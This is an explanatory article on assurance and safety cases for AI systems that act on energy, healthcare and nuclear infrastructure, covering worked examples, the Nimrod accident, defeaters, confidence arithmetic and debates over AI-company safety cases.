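# Assurance cases for AI systems that act on critical national infrastructure: what they must argue and what evidence they need

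## What an assurance case is, and what changes when an AI system can act

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. British nuclear operators have had to write safety cases since the 1960s, and operators of chemical works, oil platforms and railways have since had to do the same. These cases traditionally cover equipment designed to a specification. Energy companies and hospitals now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to give advice or take actions, and its behaviour comes largely from its training data. The method still applies to AI, but some of the usual arguments no longer work.

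Suppose a grid company wants an AI to change the speed of the pumps that cool a large, live transformer. Slower pumps use less electricity, but if they run too slowly, the transformer overheats and a town may lose power. What must the company show before it connects the AI, and to whom?

An assurance case is first for the company's own managers, because they make the decision. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, also lists integrators, auditors, certifiers, regulators and affected members of the public as possible readers. They need the case when they accept the basic concept, when they decide to deploy, when something changes, and when they retire the system. For British nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) points to a licence condition that requires the operator to produce an adequate safety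 case for any operation that may affect safety. Legal duties elsewhere vary a good deal.

### The parts of a case, and one small example

The company sets out what it must show as claims, which are statements that can be true or false. Evidence is whatever the company offers to support a claim, such as test results, analyses, records or expert judgement. An argument connects the evidence to the claim. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a rule that bridges the gap from what people know or assume to the claim. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or the argument connecting them may fail. A claim applies only within the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions and inputs for which the company makes it.

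The assurance case for the transformer is short enough to present in full, using invented numbers. Its top claim is that the AI's control of the pumps cannot overheat the transformer while the electrical load stays within its rated maximum and the outside air stays between −10 and 35 °C. These limits are the operating envelope. Three subclaims support the top claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
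| The command that reaches the pumps always lies between 60 and 100 per cent of full speed, whatever number the AI puts out. | The design record of a simple electronic limiter, with no AI in it, between the AI and the pumps. A test in which engineers feed the limiter out-of-range numbers, nonsense and no signal at all. |
| At every speed in that range, the transformer stays below its temperature limit throughout the envelope. | A heat calculation for the worst combination: slowest pumps, full load, 35 °C air. A day-long run at 60 per cent speed to check the calculation. |
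| If the load or the air temperature leaves the envelope, the limiter disconnects the AI and runs the pumps at full speed. | Calibration records for the load and temperature sensors. A log of fifty forced disconnections. |

The argument joining them is that the AI can choose only from a set of safe speeds inside the envelope and cannot choose a speed outside it, so no output of the AI can overheat the transformer.

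The argument has a gap, because the day-long run held the pumps at one steady speed. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that the British safety consultancy wrote for ONR, warns that a little noise on an input may make a learned controller's output oscillate. Suppose the AI swings the pumps between 60 and 100 per cent every few seconds for a month. Each speed is safe, but the motors may wear out and stop, and then the transformer has no cooling. This defeater leaves all three subclaims true but breaks the step from them to the top claim, because "every speed is safe" does not imply "every sequence of speeds is safe". The engineers could answer it by capping how fast the command may change and testing the pumps' endurance at that rate. They could also leave it open and tell the reader so, which is legitimate in an assurance case.

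This layout is the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) form. The other common form, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), draws the same case as a tree in which each claim is a "goal", each way of splitting a claim is a "strategy" and each item of evidence is a "solution". *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains that GSN also has separate boxes for context and justification. The load and temperature limits would therefore sit beside the top goal, not inside its wording.

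The transformer case relies entirely on the limiter, the pumps and the sensors, and makes no claim that the AI performs well. This is possible only because the AI adjusts a single setting and a cheap device can limit how far that setting moves.

### From reactors to oil platforms

Safety cases grew mostly out of accidents. Britain created its nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The inspectors spent the 1960s mainly on the first commercial reactors, the Magnox type, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year required every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition came to require an adequate safety case.

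*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes how safety cases spread to other industries. In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded and killed 28 people. The newly formed Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set up a committee on major hazards, and the committee's ideas shaped the European directive that followed the 1976 chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy. British rules of 1984 then required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites. The offshore oil industry stayed outside this system until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed the safety case, and HSE applied it offshore. Rail followed later, and Feakins and colleagues also list cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

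According to Wilkinson, the operator writes the case in all the British schemes, because whoever creates the risk must manage it and nobody else knows the plant as well. An independent regulator with the power to stop the activity then challenges the case. Once the regulator has accepted it, the operator commits an offence by running the plant other than as the case describes.

A checklist is shorter than an assurance case and can work very well. Wilkinson cites British rules of 1965 that required an appointed person to inspect every safety device on a power press after each change of tools, and observes that many people credited the rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But power presses are much alike, and people already knew how they severed fingers. A checklist records what someone learned from earlier machines, whereas whoever writes an assurance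 case has to work out what could go wrong with a particular system in a particular place, and defend the answer. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1970s oil platform whose operator, while preparing a case, found long stretches of pressure relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million to fix this.

A test report also falls short, because it records what happened during the tests but doesn't explain why those tests were enough. A report on the transformer's day-long run could be entirely accurate without showing that steady speeds were the wrong thing to test. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft engineering, where engineers justify calling a system safe by the decisions they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one step among many. The assurance case must also be kept up to date after the tests. If the grid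 company fits new pumps, someone must notice that the heat run no longer describes the current machine.

None of this guarantees an honest document. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that rubber-stamps a decision already taken. Wilkinson reports that regulators find well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases make conditions look better than they are. A regulator who reads only the document can therefore misjudge an installation in either direction, so inspectors also visit the site.

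### Energy, healthcare and the way harm spreads

Critical national infrastructure means the facilities and services whose loss would seriously harm a country. The transformer belongs to this legal and political category roughly because it matters even to people who have never heard of it. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security, gives the official British definition on its *Contact Us* page. The definition covers assets, systems, networks, processes and the essential workers who run them. They count as critical if their loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services, including services whose failure could cause many deaths, or could significantly affect national security or the functioning of the state.

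NPSA's list of fourteen sectors includes energy, health, civil nuclear sites and data centres, which the UK government added in September 2024. Energy is on the list because almost every other service stops without it, and health because interrupting or corrupting the service can kill people. NPSA includes some civil nuclear sites more for the danger they pose to people nearby than for the service they provide. Not every component of a listed sector is critical. A national electricity control room plainly fits the definition, but a single clinic's appointment software probably does not.

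A wrong treatment decision usually harms one patient, but a wrong switching decision on a grid can overload a neighbouring line, which disconnects to protect itself and pushes its load onto the next line, and so on across a region. An AI that is right 999 times in 1,000 makes about ten bad decisions over 10,000 patients. Each affects one person, and an alert hospital may notice the pattern after the first few. Over 10,000 switching operations, the same error rate also produces about ten bad decisions, and one of them on a cold evening could black out a city. Average accuracy is therefore useful evidence in a clinic, where it can be compared with the accuracy of doctors, but it is much weaker evidence in a control room, where the assurance case has to address the worst single action.

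The contrast is not sharp. If two hundred hospitals use the same model, they all share its blind spot, and the total harm may be large even though each hospital sees only one or two odd cases. Hospitals also depend on electricity, so a power failure can harm patients too.

### Four levels of autonomy

How much a case must prove depends heavily on what the AI can do without a person. Adelard distinguishes four levels, and the AI itself takes action only at the upper two. Adelard's examples come mostly from nuclear plants, but power grids and hospitals have equivalents.

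| Level | What the AI does | Energy example | Healthcare example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information; people interpret it and decide | Retrieves maintenance records for a control-room engineer | Summarises a patient's notes for a doctor |
| Advice | Suggests an action, which a person must actively accept | Recommends which transformer to take out of service for repair | Recommends a drug dose, which a doctor prescribes or rejects |
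| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a fixed limit; a person can step in | Sets the speed of cooling pumps within a fixed range | Adjusts an insulin pump up to a preset maximum dose |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out sequences of actions across several connected systems, with little oversight | Reroutes power after a fault by operating many switches in turn | Runs a patient's intensive care: orders tests, changes drugs, adjusts the ventilator |

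At the information level, a tool that only fetches documents may be nearly harmless, but summaries are harder to check because they can leave things out. A doctor may catch a false statement in a summary of a patient's notes, but nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing. Adelard expects operators to check the output against their other sources, but questions whether they will have the time and knowledge to do so, since organisations often buy such tools to get through more work or to employ less skilled staff.

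When an AI system gives advice, the safety argument depends partly on the judgement of the person receiving it. People can rely on the AI too much, perhaps because it did well on easy examples and they assume it does equally well on hard ones. They can also learn to ignore it after a run of false alarms and miss a real one. If a doctor accepts nearly every suggestion within seconds, a system classed at the advice level is in practice close to control. A case that counts the doctor as a safeguard therefore needs evidence of what doctors do with the suggestions.

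The transformer falls under limited control. Engineers can often list the ways the AI's output at this level may be wrong (too high, too low, a false alarm, a missed one), even though they cannot predict when. Under full autonomy they cannot make such a list, because nobody can write down every sequence of actions that a planning system might produce, let alone sort the safe ones from the unsafe. A monitor, a separate component that watches the AI and intervenes at a limit, could then react only once the plant had entered a bad state. Adelard expects full autonomy to remain confined to jobs where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space, unless there is real progress in assurance. It recommends that the industry work out its methods on the lower three levels first.

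The levels are a guide, and Adelard accepts that a system can show features of several at once. For example, one AI agent may fetch a record, suggest a dose and book a test. It is safest to build the case for the highest level at which the system can act, since the problems of the lower levels normally also arise at the higher ones.

### Why learned behaviour unsettles the usual argument

The transformer case included no claim about the AI's own behaviour. Once the actions are too many or too complicated for a limiter, the company has to make such a claim, which raises problems that conventional software mostly does not.

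For conventional software, engineers start from a specification that defines the right response to every input. They trace each requirement into the design, code and tests, and look for places where the product departs from it. An AI component typically has no complete specification. Adelard explains that if someone could state the correct output for every input, a programmer could write that as ordinary software and nobody would need the AI. Developers instead have a broad aim, such as "find the people in this image", and a large set of examples. The examples then serve as the specification, whether or not they match what the developers meant. A reviewer cannot point to a line in the trained model that implements a given requirement.

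Without a specification, it is also unclear what counts as failure. A pump command of 40 per cent is wrong if the minimum is 60. A drug dose a tenth lower than most doctors would choose is harder to judge, because it may be a mistake or it may be better than the doctors' habit. Adelard notes that an AI can reach its goal by a route that nobody expected, and that its first steps may look so much like a fault that a supervisor interrupts a sound plan. The usual promise that "the system detects failures and recovers from them" means little until someone has defined failure. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue instead that the AI is no worse than the people or the system it replaces. That is reasonable, but the old arrangement often never had a safety case either, so the comparison may be with something nobody had shown to be safe.

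Performance also depends on data, which weakens testing, the evidence people usually turn to first. Engineers who test a steel beam at two loads can infer something about how it behaves at the loads in between. A trained model may do well on two similar images and fail on a third that lies between them, so testers cannot infer its performance on untested images, and there are far too many possible images to test them all. Developers commonly split one collection of data into a part for training and a part for testing, so a good score shows that the model fits that collection. If the collection contains no patients over eighty, the score does not measure how well the model performs on them.

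Drift is a change over time in the data or the setting that makes earlier test results less relevant. For example, sensors age, hospitals change their equipment, and the mix of patients shifts. Because of drift, an AI's operating envelope has to describe how often different inputs occur as well as their upper and lower limits. Retraining the model on new data can correct for drift, but it can also alter the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original problem. Adelard points out that even the order of the training examples can change the result, and concludes that any change to the training process will probably require complete revalidation of the model. Lee and colleagues add a newer difficulty for products built on another company's language model. The supplier may update the model without notice, leaving the hospital with test results for a model it no longer uses.

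Adelard considers the lack of a clear specification and the limits of testing "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. In one place its report says it is infeasible for an AI component to achieve the reliability of conventional software, but its conclusions say only that nobody can show such reliability. The narrower claim is easier to defend. It is an expert judgement about what engineers can demonstrate, not a measurement of how often AI systems go wrong, so a more capable model would not by itself overturn it.

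### As low as reasonably practicable

Adelard does not conclude that AI must stay out of nuclear plants, because British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not zero. HSE's *ALARP* page explains that this means weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes for the principle that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible".

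The ALARP test is deliberately weighted towards safety. HSE tells companies that they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a device that stops the transformer's pumps from oscillating costs £20,000 and would prevent an expected £15,000 of harm. A company weighing only cost against benefit would reject it. Under ALARP the company would very probably have to buy it, because £20,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £15,000. How large the gap must be to count as "gross" is unsettled in the nuclear industry. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an expert panel would review how the industry applies the underlying framework for tolerable risk, and the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear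 regulation*.

Under ALARP, an AI component of doubtful reliability may be acceptable if it removes a larger danger, for instance by sending a robot where a person would otherwise receive a dose of radiation, provided that the remaining risk is tolerable. But ALARP also requires a justification for using an AI that does no harm. The three subclaims about the transformer would hold just as well if a random number generator chose the pump speeds, and Adelard uses this comparison to argue that limits on the output are never sufficient by themselves. The grid company still has to show why it prefers the AI to the conventional alternative, here a thermostat.

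## The Nimrod aircraft safety case, and how weak points in an argument are found

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished about eighteen months earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Safety engineers still cite the Nimrod safety case as a standard example of "paper safety".

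### A hazard left open

The fire began in a compartment low in the fuselage, beside a fuel tank. A duct through the compartment carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to a summary of the accident by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. He thought the fuel most probably came from a tank that overflowed during refuelling, or failing that from a leaking pipe coupling. The compartment had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it. The danger built up in stages as designers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a branch in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989.

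Rules introduced in September 2002 made a safety case compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

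According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified" when it handed over the work. Hazard H73, the risk of fire around the hot-air duct, was in both groups. The safety case therefore listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had properly assessed it.

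The MOD, BAE's customer, signed off the safety case while hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were open. The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised.

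The MOD team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it as more likely, which would have led to further action. A burst in part of the same duct system on another Nimrod in November 2004 had also been a warning.

Haddon-Cave blamed this carelessness on an assumption, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. On that assumption, writing the safety case was only paperwork. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. This conclusion is counterfactual, but it is easy to believe because the hazard had already been identified and numbered.

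He thought the fault went well beyond one aircraft. Military safety cases had become what he called self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that the equipment was safe when they should have looked for what might make it unsafe. The safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote these documents in back offices. The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in the work, and most did not know that the Nimrod safety case existed.

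Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to write its cases in-house, keep them short, give front-line staff a major role and rename them "risk cases". In a statement of December 2009 he welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

### Three places where an argument can fail

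The argument for the Nimrod was roughly that the aircraft was acceptably safe because engineers had listed and rated its hazards and it had flown for thirty years. This argument was open to defeaters, or reasons for doubt, against the claim, the evidence and the step from the evidence to the claim.

A rebutting defeater is a direct reason to think that a claim is false. The Nimrod's physical layout provided one, because fuel could collect beside a very hot duct in a compartment where nobody could put out a fire. Anyone who accepts this has to reject the claim that the risk was tolerable, however good the paperwork was. Only a change to the aircraft or to how the RAF flew it could have answered the objection.

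An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence offered for a claim. The grade "improbable" deserved little trust as evidence because the fleet had a history of fuel leaks from the 1970s and 1980s, and the burst duct of 2004 showed that the hot-air system could fail too. These facts do not prove that the aircraft would catch fire, but the remedy would have been to reassess the hazard using the maintenance records.

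The argument from the Nimrod's thirty years of flying had what engineers call an undercutting defeater, which is an objection to the step from evidence to conclusion. The flying record was real, but for the first twenty years the aircraft had no permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, and the RAF began to use the fleet much harder in the late 1990s, when the aircraft were already old. The record therefore mostly covered younger aircraft doing lighter work, and did not imply that the fleet was still safe. The oscillating pumps in the transformer case were also an undercutting defeater.

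Knowing the kind of weak point matters because a test that addresses one kind may do nothing about another. More flights, for example, would have added to the Nimrod's record without making it more relevant.

### Looking for doubts and writing them down

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case collected reasons to believe that the aircraft was safe. In eliminative argumentation, the writer looks for reasons to doubt the case instead. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the method from an old idea in philosophy, that we have more reason to believe a claim as we eliminate reasons to doubt it. The writer asks what would make each claim, item of evidence and step in the argument wrong. They record each answer in the case as a "defeater", then eliminate it with evidence or leave it unresolved. A case with eight of ten defeaters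 eliminated scores "8|10", which is a count and not a probability.

The score counts only the doubts that someone thought to list, and it gives minor doubts the same weight as serious ones.

In 2020, Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the American research institute SRI International set out a broader method called Assurance 2.0, which is stricter about the steps in an argument. The subclaims must together imply the claim above them, and the writer must explain why they do. The writer must also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose the Nimrod's flaw would start a fire once in forty years of flying on average. The aircraft would still have a nearly even chance of flying for thirty years without a fire, so a clean record would be only about twice as likely from a sound aircraft as from a flawed one. The record that people treated as decisive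 would therefore be weak evidence that the aircraft was safe.

Assurance 2.0 also makes the search for defeaters part of the method, and the case must record any remaining doubts with a reason for accepting them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that some of the searchers come from outside the company and have the explicit job of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. These outsiders also have to read the documents, which QinetiQ, in roughly this role on the Nimrod, did not do properly.

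A doubt that someone raises in a meeting can vanish when that person changes jobs. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording it. They reviewed 46 papers, most of them on assurance cases and some on neighbouring subjects such as AI auditing, and drew out 16 things that a good record should contain, such as who found the defeater, what assumptions lie behind it and what risk remains after the fix. The card arranges these under six questions, below a header with an identifier, a version and a status. Their questions can be applied to the Nimrod, with entries that follow the Review except for the suggested remedies:

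| Question | Entry for Hazard H73 |
|---|---|
| What is under challenge? | The rating of a fire around the hot-air duct as "Tolerable". |
| Why does it matter? | Fuel and a 400-degree duct share a compartment with no fire suppression. The rating assumes that fuel rarely gets there, but the fleet has a history of leaks. |
| Who raised it? | Nobody. The maintenance crews at RAF Kinloss were the people to ask. |
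| When does it arise? | During refuelling in the air, if a tank overflows. At any time, if a coupling leaks. |
| Where does it apply? | The dry bay beside the No. 7 tank, across the fleet. |
| How will the team deal with it? | Status: open. Shut off the duct in flight, stop refuelling in the air or fit fire suppression. |

Gohar and colleagues tried the card on a small drone and a circuit made of DNA strands. The drone must detect and avoid other aircraft while flying out of its pilot's sight. Its safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, because one sensor can cover for another. Filling in the "why" section revealed that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The DNA circuit, a technology that might one day deliver drugs inside the body, must register the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Using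 the card, the researchers found that the circuit's timing tolerances came from idealised conditions that the laboratory did not reproduce.

The drone's card also shows that the form doesn't prevent someone from entering a remedy that fails to address the stated problem. The card's "why" section describes a badly calibrated sensor, but the remedy is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun. This should help with glare but does nothing for the calibration. A careful reviewer can spot the mismatch because both entries are on one page.

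Gohar and colleagues filled in the cards themselves and describe the two trials as a first demonstration. Nobody has yet measured whether teams with cards find more defeaters than teams without them. The more useful finding may be that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The group also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many harmless doubts and leaves out the serious ones so that the case looks robust. Cards also help only if someone reads them. In the Nimrod safety case, H73 was left unresolved even though it already had an identifier and the status "Open".

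### How small doubts add up

Even a good case leaves some doubt about each part, and the doubts accumulate faster than most people expect. Suppose a top claim depends on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, so that the truth of one tells you nothing about the others, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

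0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Ten subclaims that each look nearly certain therefore give about 60 per cent for the set.

Independence is a strong assumption, and often nobody knows whether it holds. Without it, the probability that all ten subclaims are true could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely scenarios, and each subclaim is false in five of them. In the worst case, no two subclaims are false in the same scenario, so fifty scenarios contain a false subclaim and the whole argument holds in only the other fifty. In the best case, all ten subclaims are false in the same five scenarios, and the argument holds in the other 95. In general, the probability that every subclaim is true is at least 1 minus the sum of the individual doubts, which here is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50.

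Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations, which Assurance 2.0 calls the "product" and "sum of doubts" methods, to part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The case argues that the model lacks the ability to give serious help to people planning cyberattacks. The part they chose had only seven components, but reaching 95 per cent confidence overall required 99.3 per cent in each. At doubts this small the two methods almost agree (95.2 and 95.1 per cent), so it hardly matters whether the components are independent. Confidence of 99.3 per cent is hard to justify, particularly for a judgement about what attackers will do in future. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very difficult, and more so for a complete case.

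The figures above apply when every subclaim is essential. The risk is lower when two independent lines of argument each support the same claim. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1 per cent of the time. In the transformer case, the heat calculation and the day-long run would not be independent if both relied on the same temperature sensor, because a fault in that sensor would undermine both.

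The 60 per cent is the probability that the argument holds, not that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it is bad. Being 95 per cent confident that the pumps cannot overheat the transformer doesn't mean expecting it to overheat one day in twenty. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast, where "sunny tomorrow" is the claim and you judge how far to trust it by the forecaster's past record. A company can raise its confidence by claiming less, for instance that the transformer will overheat less than once in a thousand years rather than never. Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who wants to give a failure rate like this to state it in the claim and argue for it, for example from a long run of failure-free tests.

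The individual percentages usually come from somebody's judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried to make this more repeatable by using language models instead of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds. Others can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning, which is an advantage over an estimate given in a meeting. But models trained on much the same text may well share their mistakes, so their estimates can be consistent and still wrong.

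They conclude overall that credible numbers are hard to produce but that trying to produce them improves the case. This seems right, and it suggests using the numbers mainly to decide where to work next. They propose ranking defeaters by how likely each is to be true, how much it would damage the argument and how much effort it would take to resolve. Putting a bare "95 per cent confident" on the front page is more dangerous because, as Gohar and colleagues note, people can manipulate measures of confidence to give an illusion of rigour.

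### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Some critics think the Nimrod's failure follows from the safety case format itself, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that agrees and explain away the rest (confirmation bias). The best-known critic is the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). As Andrew Rae summarised her view on the System Safety Mailing List in 2014, regulators are also at risk, because reading a safety case draws them into the writer's way of thinking when they ought to act as opponents. As an alternative, critics usually have in mind prescriptive regulation, which works like the checklist for power presses.

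Not all the engineers on that mailing list were persuaded. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, the people who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from it "in spades". Another contributor, who had worked on a three-year rail project, agreed that the bias exists but thought it affected every kind of regulation. He or she had found the safety case a clean way to communicate with the rail authority. These are the opinions of experienced people, not data. To answer them, the critics need to show that false verdicts of "safe" are more common with safety cases than with the alternatives, not just that they happen.

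Nimrod is weak evidence about whether safety cases work, because it is one bad safety case with no count of the good ones. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the Review named safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, and Haddon-Cave said in a speech that they had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people false security. But the fire hazard was decades older than the safety case, and in the same speech he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Wilkinson's story of the oil platform whose operator found missing valves while preparing a safety case is also weak evidence, because it is a single example.

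In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) defend safety cases but call the empirical evidence for them weak, describing reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They write from the University of York, where much of the modern method originated. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, since the method has always required engineers to start early.

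Habli and colleagues mainly reply that hardly any safety activity has better evidence. Serious accidents are rare, every project is different, and no company will pay to build the same aircraft twice to compare two methods. They suggest asking instead whether safety cases do better than a rival method, for which systems, and how. They outline a study comparing three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that the existing software standard requires. Researchers would compare how well engineers understood the hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument would make little difference for a conventional braking system but would reduce such events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If so, AI would be among the better uses for a safety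 case. Nobody had run the study when they wrote, and they doubted that industry would fund it.

Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety case practice in six British industries and argued that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. This removes some of the temptation to argue towards a predetermined conclusion, but also some of the pressure to have a good answer.

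### Safety cases at AI companies

The same dispute has arisen over AI, where several companies that build the most capable models have included safety cases in their policies. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases would damage researchers' judgement by making them argue for safety, especially at a company that would very likely carry on even if it could not make a good case. He prefers a risk report, which gathers the strongest evidence on both sides and is reviewed by outsiders. He also gives the best objection to his own view, which is that when evidence is scarce, a developer that must argue for safety will fail and may have to stop, whereas one that writes a risk report may find no compelling evidence of danger and go ahead.

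Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, but expects that demanding safety cases will produce mostly bad ones. Changing the format does not fix everything either. Anthropic has since published a 104-page risk report, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes it for conspicuously omitting some risks and recommends adding a section on "Risks Not Considered".

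Feakins and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in their March 2026 critique. They think safety cases suit advanced AI but that AI developers have adopted the name and little of the method. Developers typically write their cases after training and argue that a model is safe to release because tests did not find it doing anything dangerous. An engineer would start much earlier by listing the hazards, and would then remove those that design can eliminate, reduce the others, and record who accepts the remaining risk. For a model that might help someone make a chemical weapon, this could mean changing the training data, which is too late to do once the finished model is being tested.

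Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. For example, they object that the cyberattack case Barrett and colleagues used puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the AI "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", with no argument to connect the two. Reviewers cannot raise an undercutting defeater against that step because nobody has written it down. The omission makes the case look stronger than it is, and means the confidence calculation may have needed more than seven components.

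Feakins and colleagues say that AI developers justify safety cases by their successful use in other industries, and that this justification fails if the developers abandon the proven techniques. The weakness in this critique is that Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the 2021 paper that called the evidence for those techniques weak. The critique still works as a point about consistency, because a company that relies on the reputation of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power ought to do what those industries do. It does not show that doing so would make AI safer, and the sample case it offers is only an outline.

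Their most practical objection for a hospital or a grid company concerns scope. One influential proposal for AI safety cases, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, considers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer could make that case in full without addressing a wrong drug dose that kills one patient. The hospital would have to identify that hazard itself and make the safety argument for its own wards, but it would still depend on the developer for some of the evidence, such as what went into the training data.

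## Nuclear plants: three ways to argue that an unreliable AI component is acceptable

Like the hospital, the operator of a nuclear plant can rarely learn enough about an AI component to show that it will behave well. Adelard's March 2026 report for ONR therefore advises operators to make the safety case for the wider system, which it calls an "AI-modulated system". This includes the AI, its sensors and valves, the people who supervise it, the data used to develop it and the organisation that maintains it. Adelard avoided the more common term "AI-enabled" because it implies a benefit that nobody has yet shown.

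British nuclear operators normally justify safety software by showing that its developers followed good practice at every stage, which the industry calls "production excellence", and by arranging an independent assessment of the finished product. Adelard finds both methods weaker for AI. Good practice in training models changes too fast to define, and following it would not remove faults the way a design review does. Independent assessors mostly have to test the trained model as a black box. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) also argues for looking at the whole system. It criticises the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and calls for reversing it.

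Widening the case does not make the AI predictable, however. Engineers usually look for hazards by asking how each component can fail and what would follow, and for an AI component they cannot complete the list. The operator needs an argument that works without it. Adelard offers three possible claims:

- Tolerance: whatever the AI puts out, no hazard follows.
- Protection: the AI could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it.
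- Trade-off: the AI could cause a hazard, but it removes more serious risks, and the remaining risk meets the ALARP test.

A real safety case would usually combine them, because different hazards of the same AI may need different claims.

### Tolerance: every output is safe

An unreliable AI component is easiest to justify when it has no connection to any safety function. For example, an AI that searches maintenance logs for trends cannot shut down a reactor or stop it from shutting down. But engineers read its results, and they may postpone a repair if it wrongly reports that everything is normal. So the operator still has to trace where the output goes and who relies on it.

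If the AI does control equipment, the operator needs a limit on the AI's output. The limit may come from the component's design, conventional software that caps a value, or a physical stop on a valve. The rest of the plant has no check on whether the output is correct, and it keeps running either way.

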